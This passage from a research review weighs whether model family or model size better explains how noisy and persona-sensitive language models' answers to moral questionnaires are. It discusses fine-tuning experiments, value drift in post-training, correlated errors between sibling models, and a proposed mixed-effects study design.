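Costa and Vicente come closest to a controlled test of the inference, because they used the same questionnaire, characters and temperature as the original study. They started with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (397 billion). They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code as a control, with identical settings and a single pass through the data.

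They describe these models as four families, but all of them come from two developers, OpenAI and Alibaba. They also call the original versions "base" models, although the developers had already tuned them into assistants. The experiment therefore adds to the developers' training and does not replace it.

Robustness fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code, which correspond to about 2.5 and 4 times as much noise. The losses after insecure code ranged from 66% to 88%, or between three and eight times as much noise. In the original study, the Grok, DeepSeek and Llama models were about 3.6 times as noisy as the GPT models on the loyalty questions. A short round of harmless training can therefore increase noise by an amount comparable to the difference between these families.

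A general loss of ability doesn't explain the noise. After training on insecure code, none of the four models became detectably less accurate on 228 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. In a simple check of whether GPT-4o could still follow the questionnaire's instructions, all three versions had to look up a letter in a table and return the number beside it, and they were right in all 300 attempts. But after either kind of training, GPT-4o and Qwen3 more often gave different answers to the same knowledge question, so the extra noise is not specific to moral judgment.

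Training on the secure code also damaged Qwen3 more broadly. The coherence of its answers to open questions fell from 99 to 46 on a scale from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o's fell only from 99.5 to 98.4. Some of Qwen3's lost robustness could be a side effect of that damage, so GPT-4o is the more convincing case.

Costa and Vicente left a fifth model, DeepSeek V3.1, out of the main analysis because both of its retrained copies answered most of the open questions with code. Its robustness was already low, at 4.08, and fell by about 35% after either kind of training. Including it would reduce the average losses to about 55% for secure code and 67% for insecure code. The main finding would still hold, but not every model would lose more robustness from insecure code than from secure code.

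### Whether later training changes susceptibility

Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average, while the most susceptible of the 15 models in the original study exceeded the least susceptible by only 58%. Later training alone can therefore change susceptibility by more than the range between developers, so pre-training does not fully determine it.

A weaker form of the claim by Costa and colleagues may still be right. Training a model to write unsafe code is not normal post-training, and milder training changed susceptibility much less. Training GPT-4o on secure code raised its susceptibility by only 1% when it was measured with a personality questionnaire instead of the moral one, even though its robustness fell by more than half. DeepSeek's susceptibility rose by 6% after training on secure code. Ordinary training may therefore have a large effect on repeat noise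 and a small one on persona shifts, which would explain why developers differ so much more in repeat noise.

Costa and Vicente also examined how Qwen3 represents characters internally. They gave each version of the model 1,000 character descriptions and recorded its internal state after each of its 94 layers, the successive steps in which it processes text. Each state is a list of 4,096 numbers. To estimate how many independent directions the characters vary in, they calculated the participation ratio:

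PR = (sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²)

Here each λ is the variance along one direction. PR would be 10 if the characters varied equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lay along one. At the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on the insecure code than in the original model. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than any change after training on the secure code.

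This suggests that later training can change how a model distinguishes characters as well as which character it plays by default. However, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point when averaged over all layers. Each kind was also run only once, so another run might give a different result.

Costa and Vicente also pooled each version's ratings and measured how far apart the distributions were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average divergence between the original models was 0.19 bits, or about 0.25 without each model's comparison with itself, which is always zero. The original models differed from the versions trained on secure code by an average of 0.57 bits, and from those trained on insecure code by 2.03. Even the harmless training on secure code therefore changed the mix of ratings more than the choice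 of model did, though the original models came from only two developers and may be unusually alike.

These results show that further training can produce gaps as large as those between families, but not that post-training created those gaps. Every round of further training lowered robustness, but to explain Claude's lead we would want to see post-training that raises it. Perhaps the developers' own post-training had made the answers sharply peaked and the new training partly undid this. But any narrow training might also disturb a model and add noise, whatever had made its answers stable.

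### The same training at two sizes

In a smaller extension, Costa and Vicente trained copies of two models of very different sizes on the same four datasets. Three contained harmful advice, about health, money and sport, and the fourth contained sound medical advice as a control. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time, while Qwen3.6 has 35 billion and uses 3 billion.

Training on sound medical advice lowered robustness by 26% in both models, despite the elevenfold difference in total size. Training on harmful advice lowered it by 38% to 47%. These results don't suggest that a larger model better resists the noise that further training adds. But the two models also belong to different generations, so one pair can't rule out an effect of size.

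Susceptibility again changed less than robustness. It rose by 4% to 16% after the harmful advice, and several of these increases were small compared with their standard errors. After the sound advice, it fell by 2% in one model and 13% in the other.

Training settings seem to matter as well as the data. Qwen3.5 lost at least 66% of its robustness after training on the insecure code, but at most 47% after training on the harmful advice. Costa and Vicente used a learning rate for the advice that was one twentieth of the rate for the code, so each training step changed the model less. They warn that the differences in results may reflect these settings. This is a problem for any explanation of family effects that considers only the data, because developers also choose their own settings and rarely publish them.

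### Average stances through post-training

It would help to know which step of post-training matters most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during supervised fine-tuning and then during preference optimisation. They trained four base models on the same data: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion.

The researchers tested the models at intervals during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each model answered each question five times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of its classifications in a sample of 100. The result is an average stance on each topic, so it doesn't measure repeat noise or context shift.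 For example, a model that is 50% neutral could be neutral on the same half of the questions every time, or on a different half each time.

Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances early and sometimes by a lot. Bhatia and colleagues used WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

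The models moved towards the stances in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Stances shifted early in both model families and at both sizes. WildChat made the models more neutral than Alpaca did across topics. The dataset therefore seems to strongly affect average stance, though the study was not designed to estimate the effect of model size.

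WildChat also illustrates how post-training could make different developers' models alike. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote its replies. A Llama or Qwen model that learns from those replies takes on some of an OpenAI model's behaviour, even though it was pre-trained separately. If developers' training data overlap in this way, a quantity can vary little between model families even when post-training determines it.

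In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, preference optimisation usually had a smaller effect on the models' stances than supervised fine-tuning on WildChat. This is a safer conclusion than their own, which is that preference optimisation on two widely used datasets changed stances little or not at all. With one of those datasets, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with the algorithm PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 they report for supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, though that figure concerns a different topic.

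They suspected that the effect was small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly express similar values and differ in style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. When the smaller Llama learned to prefer supportive answers, its support on immigration rose by 0.53 with a third algorithm (DPO) and by 0.15 with SimPO, but did not change with PPO. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Two developers could therefore train the same base model on the same preference data and get models that express different values.

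These experiments do not examine the influence of pre-training, and Bhatia and colleagues leave separating it from that of post-training to future work. Their design would suit that task well because it fine-tunes each of four base models on each of two datasets, including combinations that are missing when every developer tunes only its own base model. Giving the persona questionnaire to those eight models would show how much repeat noise and persona shifts depend on the base model and how much they depend on the fine-tuning data.

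## Why family and scale are hard to separate

Costa and colleagues found that family explains nearly all the differences between models in repeat noise. Takemoto found that size explains half of the differences in distance from human preferences, and family very little. The results may differ mainly because the two studies measured different quantities. But each study's choice of models would also have favoured its own result, and most other comparisons of family and scale have similar problems.

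### The range of sizes

In a linear relationship, the variance a predictor explains is its slope squared times its own variance. Model size therefore explains more variance in a sample with a wider range of sizes, even if each tenfold increase has the same effect.

Suppose the sizes in a sample are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over w tenfold steps. Their variance is then w² ÷ 12. Takemoto's models range from 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters, so

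w = log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 0.27) = 3.57, and w² = 12.7.

If the slope is the same, size explains about 13 times as much variance in this sample as in one that covers a single tenfold step, where w² is 1. The table shows the results for Takemoto's slope of −0.10. The calculation assumes that other variation is the same in every sample, at the level that gives Takemoto's reported R squared of 50% over the full range.

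| Sizes in the sample | w | Variance from size | Other variance | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 to 1,000 billion | 3.57 | 0.0106 | 0.0106 | 50% |
| 8 to 80 billion | 1.00 | 0.0008 | 0.0106 | 7% |
| 8 to 32 billion | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 0.0106 | 3% |

A tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by 21% in all three samples, but anyone who saw only the last two R squared values would think size hardly mattered.

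Most of the series that Costa and colleagues tested contain two models, one step apart in size. Size can therefore create little difference within a series, so family explains a larger share of the variation. Their result still isn't evidence for a size effect, because a narrow range of sizes makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't flatten it, and their slope for repeat noise was close to zero. Including one very unusual family, such as Claude, also raises the share that family explains.

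Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how much the shares of variation explained by scale and by developer depend on the sample. They analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, so their results concern ability and not values. They measured scale by training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models but 45% among 122 models from major developers, because leaving out the small developers removed much of the other variation. The developer's identity explained 14% in the full sample. When they split the major developers' models into a low-compute and a high-compute half, it explained as much as 34% in one half. The narrower range of compute within each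 half was not the only reason for this higher share, because the slope for compute also differed between the halves.

When family and size overlap, the results also depend on how the explained variance is divided between them. Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition, which averages what a predictor adds over every order in which the predictors could be entered. In the earlier example, where one family has the two smaller models and the other has the two larger, size alone explains 95% of the variance and family alone explains 94%. Together they explain all of it, so size adds only 6% when entered after family. Its Shapley share is the average of 95% and 6%, or about 51%, which leaves 49% for family. This nearly even split results from the overlap and is not evidence that both matter.

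### Secret and ambiguous sizes

Takemoto relies on published estimates for the sizes of closed models. Random errors in such estimates multiply the slope for size by

variance of true sizes ÷ (variance of true sizes + variance of errors),

with everything on a logarithmic scale. If the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the variance of the errors is 0.09. Over Takemoto's full range, the true sizes have a variance of about 1.06, so the slope would lose only 8% even if every size were an estimate. In a sample made up of pairs a fourfold step apart, the variance within a pair is also 0.09, and the slope within pairs would lose half its value. Guessing sizes is therefore much riskier in the kind of sample that Costa and colleagues used, and they were right to avoid it.

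Their solution, ranking the models within each series, has two other drawbacks, both of which bias the analysis towards family. Claude Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano both get rank 0, although one could be many times larger than the other. If that difference in size affects the answers, the analysis attributes the effect to family. Ranking also treats all steps in size as equal. If noise fell steadily with size, a series with a twentyfold step would show a much bigger drop per rank than a series with a twofold step, and the two families would seem to respond differently to size when they don't.

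Estimates of a model's scale can create the opposite bias if they assume that better models must be larger. A simple check is to leave out the models whose scale is estimated. When Mertens and colleagues left out 16 proprietary models, compute was still the main source of progress among the best models. Takemoto could do the same with GPT and Claude.

Even published sizes can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Of the two Qwen models that Costa and Vicente trained on advice, one is about 11 times as large as the other by total parameters but less than 6 times as large by the parameters it uses at a time. If the second count is what matters for moral answers, total counts exaggerate the gap and make the effect of a tenfold increase in size look too weak. If only some developers build mixture-of-experts models, part of the mismatch between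 the two counts will look like a difference between families. An analyst can fit the regression with each count in turn and report both results.

### What grows along with size

Larger models are often newer, and developers train newer models on more text and tune them for longer. The table of models that Sauter and Schirmer compiled shows how quickly training has grown, even between models of similar size. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens and tuned it on more than a million examples. For Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it used about 15 trillion tokens and more than 25 million examples. In a sample whose large models are mostly recent, the measured effect of size also includes the effects of these changes in training.

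Their results illustrate the problem. The table shows boundary mass, the share of preferences that are nearly even. This measure reflects both noise across repeats and sensitivity to the form of the question.

| Grouping | Smallest group | Middle group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (under 10, 10–100, over 100 billion) | 17.0% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Training tokens (under 5, 5–20, over 20 trillion) | 27.5% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

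Sauter and Schirmer call parameter count a primary determinant of how decisive a model is. But the three models with the least training text all have 7 billion parameters, and the two with the most are Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The share of near-even preferences is three quarters lower in the Qwen3 models, although they are about the same size as the other three. They also match the group over 100 billion parameters, which consists of two DeepSeek models with 671 billion each. This suggests that training data, post-training or release date matters a great deal, but there are too few models to tell which. The seven OpenAI and Anthropic models are in neither row because their sizes and amounts of training text are secret.

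Analysts with enough open models can include both parameter count and number of training tokens in one regression. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this with 41 models on a task that involves predicting what a person with a mistaken belief will do. Only parameter count was clearly related to accuracy, which rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Training data therefore doesn't always explain an apparent effect of size, but the relative effects of size and data may be different for moral answers.

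Models released later can score higher with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that reaching the same score took 7.5 times as much compute in their earliest period as in their latest, about a year and a half later. In a study of that period that ignored release dates, much of this progress would look like an effect of size if the larger models were mostly the later ones.

Distillation biases the comparison the other way. A developer distils a small model by training it to imitate a larger one, often from the same series. Suppose a large model has a repeat noise of 0.10 points, and a small model trained independently would have 0.20. If the small model learns from the large one's answers, its noise might be 0.12 instead. The gap within the family almost disappears, so size seems not to matter and family explains more. Distillation between developers makes family explain less,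 as when Bhatia and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models picked up GPT-3.5's neutral stances.

### Sibling models are not independent

We learn less from two models by one developer than from two unrelated models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared every pair among 349 models on a leaderboard of knowledge questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. These estimates account for the models' accuracy.

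Sharing a developer had a smaller effect on another leaderboard, where it raised agreement among 71 models by 2.2 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement there by 5.5 points. When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, sharing a developer had no statistically significant effect on how similar their errors were. So models from one developer resemble one another, but two accurate models from different developers can be just as similar. Kim and colleagues probably overstate the precision of their estimates, because each of the 349 models appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

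Some models are nearly copies of each other, and family labels don't always show which ones. When Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which makes sense because Meta built the vision model on the text model. More surprisingly, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and there is no public explanation for this.

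Treating siblings as independent makes results look more certain than they are. If n models come in families of m, and the correlation within families is ρ, they carry as much information about the overall average as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

unrelated models. Costa and colleagues tested 15 models in six families, so m averages 2.5. With their chance-corrected family share of 0.94 as ρ, the result is 15 ÷ 2.41, or about 6. Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) reports that a statistical model of grammar fitted the data far better once it included a term for language family.

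With only two models per family, it is also hard to distinguish an effect of size from the peculiarities of one model. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret fictional psychotherapy cases and measured how far each model's text was from the others'. This measures spread between models, on a clinical rather than a moral task. Four pairs of a smaller and a larger model showed clear differences, but not all in the same direction. The average difference over such pairs could be close to zero even if size, or something that changes with it, had a real effect in every pair.

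The share of variability attributed to family also depends on how families are defined. Vega-Barbas and colleagues count ten families by provider but eleven product lines, because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. Only five of the lines have two members. A model that is alone in its group always matches the group's average, so narrow groups inflate the share for family. They can also make a difference in size look like a difference in family, as happens when Mistral and Mixtral count as separate families. Broad groups, such as Takemoto's "Other", lower the share for family.

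### Reasoning, refusals and failed answers

Models that reason at length before answering complicate the comparison. If one developer's models reason by default and another's do not, the effect of reasoning looks like a family effect. And a small model that reasons may behave like a much larger one that doesn't, which weakens the apparent effect of size. Takemoto includes a term for reasoning, but two configurations of the same model are even less independent than two models from the same family. Vega-Barbas and colleagues dropped a seventeenth model from their study because they could not turn its reasoning off.

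Refusals can distort both the noise and the context shift. If a model gives no valid answer to one form of a question, Sauter and Schirmer record its preference for that form as 0.5. A model that refuses both the original dilemma and the altered version therefore looks undecided and unaffected by the context. Most of their models refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time, but Llama-2-7B's rate was much higher. Since developers decide how cautious their models should be, this bias will usually appear as a difference between families.

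A few broken answers can have an even larger effect. Vega-Barbas and colleagues found that 78 of their 7,160 texts were fragmentary, endlessly repetitive or in the wrong language, some because of errors at the provider. Removing this 1% of the texts cut the unexplained variance by 92% and raised the share of total variance explained by the model's identity from about 12% to 47%. Researchers who don't check for such failures could conclude that models hardly differ, or that a developer with an unreliable service makes unstable models.

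How researchers run the models can also vary with size. Sauter and Schirmer ran most of the open models themselves but used online services for the two large DeepSeek models and all the closed ones. A service may add its own instructions or filters, and their effects would look like effects of size or developer. Researchers who run models themselves often compress them to save memory, which may harm small models more. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether heavily compressed models could still define rare words, and in five of six series the larger model lost less of this ability. If compression affects moral answers in the same way, compressing every model equally would exaggerate the effect of size.

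### A design that would separate them

A better study would test several open families, each with at least four sizes that the developer trained by the same recipe. Every model would answer the same questions with the same personas and rewordings, at the same temperature and numerical precision, and with reasoning off. The analyst would then fit this mixed-effects model:

log₁₀ y(f,i) = β₀ + u(f) + (β₁ + v(f)) × x(f,i) + β₂ × t(f,i) + e(f,i)

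- y(f,i) is the average repeat noise of model i in family f. A second analysis would use the persona shift instead, and a third the shift between rewordings.
- x(f,i) is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size divided by 8 billion parameters, so it is 0 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1 for one with 80 billion.
- β₀ is the level for a typical family at 8 billion parameters, and u(f) is how far family f lies above or below it.
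- β₁ is the average effect of a tenfold increase in size, and v(f) is how much the effect in family f differs from that average.
- t(f,i) is the release date in years, counted from the average date in the sample, and β₂ is the change per year.
- e(f,i) is whatever is peculiar to the individual model.

For example, let β₀ be −0.70, which corresponds to a noise of 0.20 points. A family with u = 0.18 has a noise of 0.30 points at 8 billion parameters. If β₁ is −0.10 and v is 0.05 for this family, its 80-billion-parameter model has a predicted log noise of −0.70 + 0.18 − 0.05 = −0.57, which corresponds to a noise of about 0.27 points.

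The study should report the slope and the standard deviation of the family effect u because, unlike shares of variance, these don't automatically grow with the range of sizes. Dividing the standard deviation by the absolute value of the slope gives the increase in size that has the same effect as a typical family difference. In Takemoto's regression, the family standard deviation is 0.019 and the slope is −0.12, so a typical family difference at 1 billion parameters is equivalent to 0.16 of a tenfold step, or making the model about 1.4 times as large.

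That estimate is rough because it rests on five families. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) explains that extra benchmark questions cannot make up for a small number of systems when estimating how much systems differ, and the same holds for families. With five families, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if the study measures each family's level perfectly. For Takemoto, that would be 0.011 to 0.055, which is still well below the contribution of size. Eight families would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 2.0 times the estimate.

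*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar model for ability benchmarks. The model gives each family its own starting level but assumes that size and training tokens have the same effect in every family. The proof that its estimates approach the true values also depends on having many families.

Testing four sizes per family is worthwhile. Four sizes, each four times as large as the one before, provide ten times as much information about the slope as two sizes one fourfold step apart, which makes the standard error less than a third as large. More sizes also make it easier to spot an unusual model. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that a single such model can cause large errors in predictions of how a family's performance scales. The paper also defines a family more strictly than any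 of the moral studies do, allowing its models to differ only in parameter count and training tokens. If the amount of training text varies within a series, the equation also needs a term for it.

The families should also cover similar ranges of sizes, because otherwise family and size will again be hard to separate. Release date is also hard to separate from family when developers release all the sizes in a series together, as they often do. Including two generations from the same developer, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and treating them as one family would help.

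Each question needs several wordings, and each wording needs several runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variance into differences between questions, between versions of the same question, and between runs of the same version. The last two correspond to context shift and repeat noise, which can't be separated with only one run per version. The rewordings must also ask the same thing, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* states explicitly.

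However, more runs soon stop improving estimates of average answers. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same programming task, which makes ten runs of one task worth only about 1.0 to 1.6 separate tasks. A study of persona shifts should therefore use most of its runs to cover more questions and personas, while a study of repeat noise still needs repeated runs of each question.

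*DEPART* (2026), which analysed models' scores in many languages, found that the model's identity explained 67% of the variance in language-understanding tasks. In reasoning tasks, 46% of the variance came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, and these deviations were typically twice as large as the overall differences between models. A family could likewise be stable on one moral questionnaire and unstable on another, so the study should test several and let the family levels differ between them.

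### Models that would serve

Several open series come close to meeting these requirements.

| Series | Developer | Sizes tested, in billions of parameters | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32, 235 | 392 |
| Granite-4.0-H | IBM | 0.35, 1, 3, 7 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 14 |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI | 0.7, 1.2, 8 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 4, 12, 27 | 7 |
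| Ministral-3 | Mistral | 3, 8, 14 | 5 |

The table lists only the sizes that three studies from 2026 tested, and some of the series include others. Gemma 3, for example, also has a 1-billion-parameter model, which brings it to four sizes. *Saying, Not Knowing*, which uses four of the series, warns that other things change along with parameter count within them. Researchers would need to check each series for distillation and differences in training data. For Qwen3, they could follow *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026), which compared five sizes in compressed form and repeated three at higher precision as a check.

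*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) already comes close to this design. It compares four Qwen3 models, three Gemma 3 models and three Mistral models, and finds no systematic relationship between size and how far a model endorses limits on human rights. Three persona framings also seemed to shift the answers in similar ways at every size. But the largest model in each family is only 7 to 29 times the size of the smallest, and an effect as gradual as Takemoto's would be easy to miss on a graph. The outcome is also an average stance, so it doesn't measure repeat noise.

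All the series in the table are open, and most of their models are small, so the results might not carry over to Claude, whose low repeat noise is the most striking family difference so far. None of the moral studies described above seems to include a model released since mid-2026. Vega-Barbas and colleagues collected their data after 21 July 2026 and included DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4, but they studied psychotherapy cases. Libert and colleagues put moral questions to some of the newest models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but tested only one model per developer.
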